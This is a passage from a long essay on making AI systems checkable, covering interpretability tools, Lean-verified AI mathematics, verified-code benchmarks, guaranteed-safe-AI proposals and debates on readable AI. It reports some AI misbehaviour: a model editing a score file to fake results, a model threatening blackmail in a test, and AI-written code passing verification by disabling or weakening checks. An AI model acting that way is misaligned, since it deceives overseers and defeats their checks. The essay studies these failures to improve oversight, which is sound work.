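If models write out less of their reasoning, people will need other ways to find out how the models reach their answers. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and compute. A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated functions, so labelling units one by one explains little.

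Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to imitate parts of it using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how to draw a graph of how features affect one another in producing an answer.

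One of their prompts was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

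Using these graphs is similar to asking MYCIN HOW it reached a conclusion, but the answer is much less complete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs are built from an imitation of the model that does not match it exactly and leaves part of the network's design unexplained. People also have to use judgment to group and label the features. The published examples are successes, chosen because they taught the researchers something.

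By July 2026 Anthropic had a method that needs no imitation network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which looks inside a model for words that it is disposed to say, now or later. The researchers calculate how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the final layer, and average the result over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. If h is the vector at that layer while the model works on a new text, then

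word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The highest-scoring words are the readout.

The words in the readout often appear in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the readout before the model answered "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". The pattern therefore helped produce the answer, which researchers could not assume of a sentence in a chain of thought.

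About 25 such patterns are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's internal activity. This figure doesn't directly measure how much of the model's behaviour they explain. When the researchers removed the most active patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. If this holds for other models, a small and partly readable portion of the activity carries much of the reasoning that safety researchers most want to see.

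Anthropic has used the lens to look for misbehaviour. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false figures. In another test, designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, "fake" and "fictional" appeared before the model had written anything, and it behaved well. When the researchers suppressed the patterns behind those words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The lens can therefore detect the kind of suspicion that Apollo found in Astra's written reasoning, even when a model does not write it down.

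These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, although the company has released code so that others can try the method. The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Much of what a model does also does not depend on these patterns. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

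## Programs and proofs written by AI: a possible return to checkable artefacts

Interpretability researchers try to understand the network itself, but people can also check what it produces. Answers in ordinary prose are hard to check, but language models can also write mathematical proofs and computer programs, some of which a machine can check completely. If a proof passes such a check, it doesn't matter that nobody understands the weights of the model that wrote it.

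### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, so that a machine can check every step. OpenAI and many mathematicians use one called Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple theorem that shows what the check involves:

*If x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0.*

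The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1, so the product isn't negative. In Lean, the writer states the theorem, gives the factorisation and cites the rules that justify each step. If the writer gives (x − 1)(x + 1)² by mistake, Lean rejects the proof because the two expressions differ, as at x = 0, where the original is 1 and the wrong version is −1.

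A small part of Lean, the kernel, decides whether a proof is accepted. The software around it can search for proofs or call a language model, but a mistake there cannot get a false step past a sound kernel. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze, makes this point about OpenAI's work. The organisers of the neural network verification competition want competing tools to supply proofs of this kind.

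People still have to trust the kernel, so it helps to run a proof through several independent checkers. A public benchmark for comparing these checkers was announced on Lean's website in 2026. People also have to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and does not contain "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in a 249-page document. By noze's count, a reader who trusts Lean needs to check only 12 formal statements. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts were annoyed about citation rather than correctness. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, which a proof checker cannot detect.

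### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

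Lean proofs covered only part of the collection. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solved problems, about a third, had Lean code at release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) later reported Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the main results, citing OpenAI's manuscript repository.

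A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. None of the three had a Lean proof, as the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Trying to formalise the faulty argument would have exposed the wrong sign.

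People disagree about how far to trust the rest. thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they have found few. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The small number of known errors would be better evidence that the papers are correct if more people had been able to read them. Many are over 100 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, but only one of the seven had a Lean proof. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified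 manuscripts first.

OpenAI has not released the problems that the model failed to solve. A valid Lean proof establishes a result regardless of how many attempts failed, but the omission matters a good deal for results without one. By thezvi's account, the prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. That instruction may lead a model to produce some convincing but wrong arguments, and readers would benefit from knowing how many of these OpenAI had to discard.

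Formalising everything would take more work, though perhaps not a prohibitive amount. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Some proofs are harder to formalise because they depend on earlier theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean. Epoch AI, which tests models on mathematics, describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep result that the Lean version had to derive from first principles.

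### A valid proof of something else

Bastounis and colleagues show that a Lean proof may not support the written proof that came with it. They gave GPT-6 Astra an argument for the theorem above that used the wrong factorisation, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. Astra returned a valid proof with the right factorisation. Lean confirms that the theorem is true, but a user would be mistaken to take this as confirmation of the original argument.

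They found the same kind of mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code uses m + 5, so it is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same kind of conclusion. The difference arises because the written proof adds up terms that shrink roughly as 1/(1 + |k|)³, where k runs over pairs of whole numbers, while the Lean proof uses a fourth power, which requires the extra derivative. A second lemma, about pressure, has a different bound and a substantially different proof in the two versions.

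Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The difference between the written proof and the Lean proof is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives has no machine-checked result to rely on.

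The mismatch arises from how such proofs are usually made. A model drafts a Lean proof, runs Lean, and uses the error messages to revise the proof until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't reward staying close to the written argument, and if that argument contains a mistake, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

A wrong statement is more serious than a wrong match between two proofs, because the theorem itself is then not the one people wanted. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 gives 0. The statement a − b + b = a is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, since 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3. A wrong statement can also be too easy to prove. The kernel has no record of what the author meant, so a person has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

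Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They rank this task as harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program will ever stop, and which no algorithm can solve for all programs. Their result, like the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, is about the hardest cases, so it doesn't imply that a careful mathematician will struggle with the 12 statements in OpenAI's August document.

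### Code with proofs

Programmers can use the same method for software, where a tool checks a proof that the code meets its specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* tests whether a language model, given a formal specification, can write a program and enough of a proof for the tool to accept it. The benchmark contains more than 12,000 problems in three languages: Dafny, which has an automatic solver that fills in much of the proof; Verus, which checks programs in the widely used language Rust; and Lean, which can verify programs as well as mathematics.

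*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that models solved 82.2 percent of the problems in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean. The problems differed between languages, which could explain some of the gap. *AlgoVeri* (2026) avoided this by using matching specifications of classical algorithms in all three languages, and Dafny was still the easiest for the models. The models in the first study included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now more than a year old. The Lean figure in particular is probably out of date, because OpenAI's newer model has since written many long proofs in Lean.

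The programs in these tests are usually short. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes two of the Dafny benchmarks as textbook tasks averaging 19 lines of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) points out that there is also no agreed standard for comparing models, because researchers have not reused any Lean or Verus benchmark widely enough.

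Before language models, people wrote such proofs by hand, which was very expensive. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C needed about 200,000 lines of proof. The proof took about 11 person-years, or about 20 including the tools and methods the team developed along the way. It also relied on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code. If AI systems could do this work for the price of computing, the cost that kept formal methods to a small part of ordinary software would largely disappear, and many more programs could have proofs.

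The specification would then become the weak point. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the tool will accept the proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. This omission is easy to notice for sorting, but a company that orders a payroll system may not discover a gap in its specification until an employee isn't paid.

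A model can also get a program accepted by weakening the check. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), which examines how AI-written verified code can fail, cites Dafny's manual, which documents one marker that makes the tool assume a statement is true and another that turns off verification for part of a program. Both markers have legitimate uses during development. A simple search will find them, so reviewers should run one on AI-written code before trusting the result.

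### More code than people can read

Most AI-written code comes with no proof, so people have to test or read it, and the amount has grown very quickly. In July 2026 a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need about 1,800 hours to read them all, close to a full working year. In the same month, He et al. (2026) described review falling behind in this way.

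Each line of an AI-written program is as readable as a line of XCON's rules. But XCON became hard to maintain at 6,200 rules, even though its maintainers had written many of them. With AI-written code, there may be nobody to ask why a line is there. The model's chain of thought could serve as a record of its reasons, if someone keeps it and it matches what the model did.

A port is easier to check than new software because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Developers can run both on the same inputs and look for differences. This is still testing rather than proof, and a port that matches the original also keeps any faults it had.

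A proof would cover all inputs, but nobody could have produced one by hand at this scale. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, half a million lines would take nearly 700 person-years, and more if the difficulty increased with size, as it usually does. AI might reduce this work enough to make such proofs practical. People would then have to read the specification instead of the code, which is less work but can still be a lot. The most abstract specification of seL4 took about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the code. Nobody has written a complete formal specification of what a program like Bun should do, and its users probably disagree about some of it.

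### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this approach from programs to what AI systems do in the world. Its design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

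On a small scale, Bak and Tran's study of aircraft collision avoidance had a world model (the assumptions about how both aircraft fly), a specification (the minimum separation) and a verifier (the backward search).

The proof they obtained does not cover an intruder that turns, because their world model assumed straight flight. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson extends this objection to the whole proposal. He argues that mathematicians can prove things about symbols, but the dangers people fear most from AI involve a physical world that nobody can describe accurately enough. A few well-known equations describe an aircraft's motion, but no one has equations that predict what a new molecule will do in every human body, or how a crowd will react to a false report.

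Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can allow a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. A proof that covers the whole range then holds for anything inside it. Mobileye's rules for safe driving, for example, assume only that the car in front brakes no harder than some maximum. Operators can also watch for events outside this range and, if one occurs, switch to a simpler controller that they trust.

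Allowing for a wider range of possibilities and switching to a safe controller together remove the need for perfect prediction, but each has a drawback. A wider range forces the system to be more cautious, like a self-driving car that always allows for ice. Switching to a safe controller helps only if a safe action is still available, such as a car pulling over, which it usually can. A laboratory that has already released a harmful organism has no such option.

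Someone also has to write the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help, while people review the result. People might be able to review a model for an aircraft or a warehouse robot, but a model of an economy or ecosystem could grow as large as Cyc, too large for anyone to check by reading. A false statement anywhere in the model could make a valid proof worthless.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas and directed by Dalrymple. The programme set out to develop the mathematical tools and try them on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. The grid is a sensible place to begin because engineers already have good models of it and can say exactly what counts as a failure.

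### Turning a network into a program

None of these proposals involves interpreting the network itself. Other researchers have tried to convert a trained network into rules or a program that people can read. In the 1990s they called this rule extraction, and some started from expert systems. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, encoded specialists' rules in a network, trained it on data and then extracted corrected rules.

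Their method relies on groups of similar weights. Suppose a unit has four yes-or-no inputs, each 1 or 0, and switches on when

4a + 4b + 4c + 0.1d > 6.

One of the first three inputs gives at most 4.1, which is too little, and any two give at least 8. The input d never changes the outcome, so the unit follows the rule *IF at least 2 of a, b and c are true, THEN yes*. Without "at least", this would take three rules, one for each pair, and "at least 5 of 10" would take 252. Whether the result is readable therefore depends on the rule language.

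In practice, weights rarely fall into such neat groups. Towell and Shavlik made grouping easier by starting from rules, which gave their networks an organised structure, and by adjusting the weights towards group averages. Forcing unequal weights into groups changes the function the network computes, so the extracted rules may disagree with the network on some inputs.

Craven and Shavlik (1996) wrote a program, Trepan, that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network without examining its weights. It gives the network new inputs, records the answers and fits the tree to them. The method works on any kind of model, and users can decide how large a tree they are willing to read. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the network agree. A tree with 95 percent fidelity is a useful summary, but even if it never sends home a child with pneumonia,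 the network still might in the other 5 percent of cases. Engineers met the same problem with collision avoidance, where facts about the table did not carry over to the network that imitated it.

The gap disappears if people use the readable copy and discard the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They trained networks to play games and to balance a pole on a cart, then trained decision trees to copy them. They proved that the tree for a toy version of the video game Pong never loses. For a version closer to the original, the tree had fewer than 1,000 nodes, and they proved some robustness. The trees took in positions and speeds, not raw pictures. Playing from a screen would require another program to find the ball first, and that program would probably be a neural network.

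*Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), by Michaud and colleagues, recovers exact programs from trained neural networks. They trained small recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next, on 62 tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their method simplifies a network's internal state, groups it into a limited set of values, looks for formulas that link one value to the next, and writes the result as a short Python program. It succeeded on 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs for the tasks directly, solved 30 but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved.

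This method failed on nearly half of the tasks, even though people chose them because a small network could learn them. Unlike binary addition, recognising a dog may not be possible with a short program. In that case, an exact conversion would only replace millions of weights with millions of rules.

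## Whether the method or the task caused the loss, and what that implies for the next shift

If no short program can recognise a dog, then neural networks did not replace a verified program when they took over that task. Other tasks had readable programs before neural networks took them over. The table compares the main systems by the four requirements for verification.

| System | Specification | Parts with a known meaning | Feasible check | Stays fixed |
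|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | No, specialists disagreed | Yes, except certainty factors | In part | Local edits |
| ONCOCIN | Mostly, from written protocols | Yes | Yes, within a group of rules | Local edits |
| XCON | No | Conditions more than whole rules | No | No, half the rules changed yearly |
| Pneumonia: additive model | For deaths in hospital only | Yes | Yes | Until someone edits it |
| Pneumonia: neural network | For deaths in hospital only | Inputs and output only | Probably, with today's tools | Until retraining |
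| Aircraft: written logic (TCAS II) | Yes | Yes | In part | Until the next version |
| Aircraft: table of scores | In part | Inputs and scores only | Yes, for single outputs | Until recalculation |
| Aircraft: neural networks | In part | Inputs and scores only | Yes for single outputs, in part for collisions | Until retraining |
| Driving: perception | No | No | No | Until retraining |
| Driving: written planning code | In part, from traffic law | Yes | In part | Local edits |
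| Driving: end-to-end network | In part | No | No | Until retraining |
| Language models | No | Words of the text only | No | Until retraining |

When a network replaces another method on the same task, the specification hardly changes. Doctors could state what they wanted from a pneumonia model equally well whether it was a set of curves or a network. The replacement does change whether the model's parts have a known meaning, and often how hard the model is to check.

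The loss is clearest in planning for self-driving cars, where engineers gave up code they could read and test piece by piece. In aircraft collision avoidance the loss is partial, because engineers could still prove properties of the networks, and an unreadable table had already replaced the written logic. The loss is also partial for pneumonia, and it was avoidable, since the additive model was about as accurate as the networks. Perception lost no verifiability, because nobody could specify what a pedestrian looks like for either kind of program. Language models have no readable predecessor that did the same work, and the nearest attempt, Cyc, was too large for anyone to read.

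### The case that developers could have avoided unreadable weights

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who co-wrote the mortgage thought experiment, complained in 2022 that people would somehow have to align billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers with human wishes. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) reports that he and others have said or strongly implied in several places that the field should look for a more readable way to build AI.

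Software security is a good argument for this view. People usually get a secure program by restricting how they write it, and seldom by proving an arbitrary program safe afterwards. It is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, for example by giving every loop a fixed number of iterations, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops.

It can be hard to prove what even a very short program will do. For example, one program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved that every starting number reaches 1, although computers have confirmed it for all numbers up to 2⁷¹. A training process that can assemble any computation could produce a program like this by accident, whereas a designer can leave it out or limit the starting numbers to the range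 that computers have already checked.

*Search versus design* traces the difference to two ways of making things. Search, which includes evolution and the training of networks, tries variations and keeps what scores well. Design alternates between building something and dividing it into parts. The essay argues that people trust an artefact when they understand how it works, and that design produces more comprehensible artefacts than search. Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *Constructability*, want to apply this idea to whole AI systems. They think plainly coded AI may be feasible soon, though they describe their proposal as speculative.

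Whether design could ever produce general intelligence depends on what Azerbayev (2022) calls the legibility hypothesis, which holds that the human genome contains an algorithm for general intelligence that people could reverse-engineer. In Azerbayev's imaginary debate, Gottfried accepts the hypothesis and expects a conceptual breakthrough, while Edmund rejects it and expects progress to come from larger neural networks. One reason for hope is that the genome's three billion letters fit into about 750 megabytes, far less than the weights of a large language model. But the genome contains no description of a tyre or a traffic light, so an algorithm extracted from it would still have to learn about such things.

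Among the systems in the table, verifiability depended more on how tightly the builders restricted a system's form than on whether its contents came from a person or from training. ONCOCIN's strict rule format and the limited language of AT&T's configurator both made automatic checks feasible. The additive model for pneumonia learned its curves from data, just as a network learns its weights, but its builders allowed each term only one or two inputs. XCON's builders wrote every rule by hand but put few limits on how the rules interacted, and nobody could verify the result. All the tightly restricted systems had narrow tasks, though, so they don't show that the same limits would work for a system with general knowledge.

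### The case that any system that knew as much would be unreadable

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, does not see what the readable alternative would be. In a comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025), he asks whether its source code would contain facts such as "tyres are usually black". If so, people would have to write down an enormous number of facts, along with exceptions such as muddy tyres, and the code would be horribly complicated. If not, the code would have to be an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, and Yudkowsky considers GPT-3 inscrutable.

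Making the network smaller would not help much. An adult knows about 20,000 words, so a network with 175,000 weights would have fewer than nine for each word. Everything the system knew about tyres, for example, would have to fit in those few weights.

1a3orn blames the difficulty of interpreting language models on their subject matter. A network trained on photographs develops detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. People can write about anything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so a model of text has much more to represent. 1a3orn is highly confident that any model that predicts text as well as a transformer will also be hard to interpret at first.

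1a3orn adds that matrices may be the most convenient of the known options. A brain is also a mass of simple connected units, but its neurons fire at irregular times, and just measuring the strength of its connections would be a huge undertaking. With a neural network, researchers can copy the weights exactly and rerun any computation. Neither evolution nor engineers have produced a general intelligence that isn't built from many simple connected units, although 1a3orn concedes that this does not prove there is no other way.

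The driving example supports 1a3orn's argument, since hand-written perception code had no specification either. The pneumonia example doesn't, because every model in the 1997 comparison used the same 46 facts about a patient, and how well people could read a model depended on its form. A model of a subject as large as "all human writing" may need more content than anyone can read, but for smaller subjects the choice of method still affects how well people can read the model.

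### Labels

Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that symbolic models are not readable to begin with. In a textbook diagram, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear because every node has an English name, but the calculations don't use the names, so replacing them with random strings would give the same answers. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which both affect a person's sleep, which in turn affects the next day's work.

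To establish that a node stands for rain, someone has to compare it with the weather. Researchers must do the same kind of checking to find out what a unit in a neural network detects. Wentworth even suggests that people are lucky deep learning is winning, because its nodes have no labels to give them a false sense of understanding.

MYCIN partly supports Wentworth's argument. Its rules would have worked just as well if its builders had called Neisseria something else, and its parameter for a "significant" organism came to mean two different things under one name. But labels did affect MYCIN's answers when doctors entered facts. A doctor who was asked whether an organism was gram-negative had to connect the word to what was on the slide, and could only have guessed if a random string had replaced it. Any expert system that gets facts from people depends on labels in this way. Wentworth's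 argument works better for nodes whose values a program computes from raw data, because nobody has to understand their names for the program to run.

Byrnes agrees with most of Wentworth's argument but finds the title too strong. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a task and deep learning needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is plainly easier to interpret, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't interpret either. The pneumonia models are closer in size to the first case, with 56 graphs in the additive model and about 600 weights in the 1997 network.

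Others in the discussion of Wentworth's post argued that structure helps even when a model is too large for anyone to read. If researchers discovered that a neural network was applying a known inference method to a huge Bayesian network, they would consider it great progress, even if most of the nodes were still unexplained. Someone who builds a Bayesian network knows from the start that it works this way, and has fewer places to search for dangerous computations.

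A commenter also listed large handwritten models, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-making program RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. There may be no one who understands all of any one of them, but they are far more readable than a trained network. The reply was that such models are useful but not enough for general intelligence. A model of the whole world would also need to cover fashion etiquette and which theorem to try on a maths problem, and might be a billion times more complicated than today's small readable models. People also already had equations for the subjects that game engines and epidemic simulators cover, but not for etiquette.

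### What Legg proved about predictors

Some people in this dispute rely on a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studies programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The complexity of a predictor p, written K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. The theorem says:

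*If p can learn every computable sequence of complexity n or less, then K(p) > n − c,*

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n.

For any given predictor, Legg's proof constructs a sequence that defeats it, by always choosing the digit that the predictor did not guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit, the sequence starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence that this predictor gets wrong at every step.

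A program that generates the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor p and a few extra instructions, which take c bits. The complexity of the sequence is therefore less than K(p) + c. If p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, the defeating sequence must have complexity above n. So K(p) + c is greater than n, which proves the theorem. Legg also shows that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n can learn all these sequences.

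The theorem applies to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. It does not imply that a predictor must be as complex as any particular thing it predicts, although people sometimes cite it that way. For example, a string of a million random bits repeated forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition can learn it.

Legg describes one fixed, simple predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can compute the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. Any sequence that requires a complex predictor must therefore be practically impossible to compute. The simple predictor would be useless in practice, because it runs an exponentially growing number of programs for an exponentially growing time. But because it exists, we cannot conclude from the theorem alone that an AI system must be complex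 to predict the ordinary world. An argument for that would have to account for limited time and data.

Complexity in Legg's sense also differs from unreadability. The 400-page specification of TCAS II is complex, but aviation experts could review it. The program that halves and triples numbers is short and clear, yet nobody has been able to prove what it does for every number.

Legg's final theorem shows that any consistent formal system that can express claims about what predictors learn has a limit m. When n is greater than m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even if it does. Suppose a program searched through all possible proofs until it found one for some predictor, and then printed that predictor. The program would need a fixed number of bits plus roughly log₂ n bits to state n, so the predictor it printed could not be much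 more complex than that. But by Legg's first theorem, such a predictor must have a complexity of about n, which is far larger when n is large, so the search cannot find a proof.

Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long, so the limit applies even to quite small programs. It applies equally to handwritten programs and trained networks, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The only proofs it rules out are of one extremely broad ability. Engineers can still prove narrower properties, as they did for the collision avoidance networks.

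### Readable goals with unreadable knowledge

Wyeth partly agrees with each side, in an essay presented as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. Wyeth thinks people could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. A perfectly compressed file looks random because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a system with deep knowledge might also look random, except to a machine that can run it.

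Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, under which some problems have no best program because there is always a faster one. A commenter explains that the faster programs in the proof save time by storing results in a table. Thompson's chess program worked in much the same way, and people who read its table learned nothing from it.

A short algorithm would not be safe just because it was short. Developers know exactly what pretraining rewards, which is giving a high probability to the next token, but this doesn't tell them what the finished model will try to do. Another commenter replies that a well-understood design could at least prevent particular failures. For instance, a stranger's promise of an astronomical reward could not sway a system that never gave tiny probabilities too much weight. But a safe system would have to prevent every failure, and understanding a design well may only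 tell people how it will fail.

The collision avoidance table is a good example of what Wyeth expects, because a short, readable calculation produced its unreadable scores. But its developers could still read the system's goal in the penalties they had set, and they knew how it chose between advisories.

Some people therefore hope for systems whose goals and decision procedure are readable, even if their knowledge of the world is not. *Limits to legibility* uses the Go program AlphaGo to illustrate how readable such a system might be. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, and people can follow that search as a series of board positions. It also has a network that estimates how promising each position is, based on a huge number of games, but nobody can trace a given estimate back to those games. The essay concludes that people could follow part of AlphaGo's reasoning, but not the most important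 part.

A readable goal also has to refer to something in the world. An aircraft designer can define a near-collision as a distance of less than 500 feet. A goal such as "do not harm patients" would have to use whatever concept of harm the system has learned, and people would first have to find that concept and check it against their own. Mobileye's safety rules have a simpler version of this problem because they depend on the perception network. Today's language models have no separate goal to read, because the same weights store what the model knows and determine what it does.

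A different proposal is to change the task so that it no longer needs unreadable knowledge. *Abstraction boundaries and bubbles of legibility* compares this to digital electronics. The voltage in a wire can take any value, but engineers make components whose voltages settle at one of two levels, so programmers can think in zeros and ones and ignore the physics. Similarly, a company could build a factory with no people in it, where machines would need neither vision nor English because they follow marked paths and exchange messages in a formal language. Engineers could then concentrate on specifying what the factory must deliver and what must never leave it, such as toxic fumes.

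Aviation already works partly like this. Aircraft carry transponders, so a collision avoidance system doesn't have to find other aircraft in a camera image. This equipment explains much of the difference between aircraft and cars in the table. But aircraft are easier to equip than every child and dog near a road. People also still have to state precisely what they want from a sealed factory, and according to the post, sabotage could force the factory's machines to deal with the messy world again.

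The change of method therefore caused a loss for planning and for predictions from medical records, but none for perception. For general knowledge, neither side has proved its case, because nobody has built a readable system that contains as much knowledge as a language model.

### What two precedents can predict

The argument from precedent uses one change of method that made AI harder to check and one that made it easier. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a forecast. If s of n past cases were favourable, the estimated chance that the next one will be favourable is

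(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, that they all have the same chance of being favourable, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at first. One favourable case out of two gives (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 1/2, the same as with no cases at all, (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 1/2. The two cases make extreme values a little less plausible, but a forecaster learns almost nothing from them, because the middle 90 percent of possibilities only narrows from 5–95 percent to about 14–86 percent.

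Even this small amount of information depends on which changes count and what makes one favourable.

| Cases counted | Favourable | Estimate for the next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 0 | 1/2 |
| Rules to neural networks, and agents to language models | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| The same two, judged by formal verification alone | 0 of 2 | 1/4 |
| The same two, plus rules to statistical methods (harder to check) | 1 of 3 | 2/5 |
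| The same two, plus training models to reason in text (easier to check) | 2 of 3 | 3/5 |
| All four | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |

There are good reasons for each of these choices. Statistical methods had already made language systems harder to read about twenty years before the 2012 deep learning breakthrough. Training models to reason at length in text gave monitors much more to read, but that change could equally count as part of the shift to language models.

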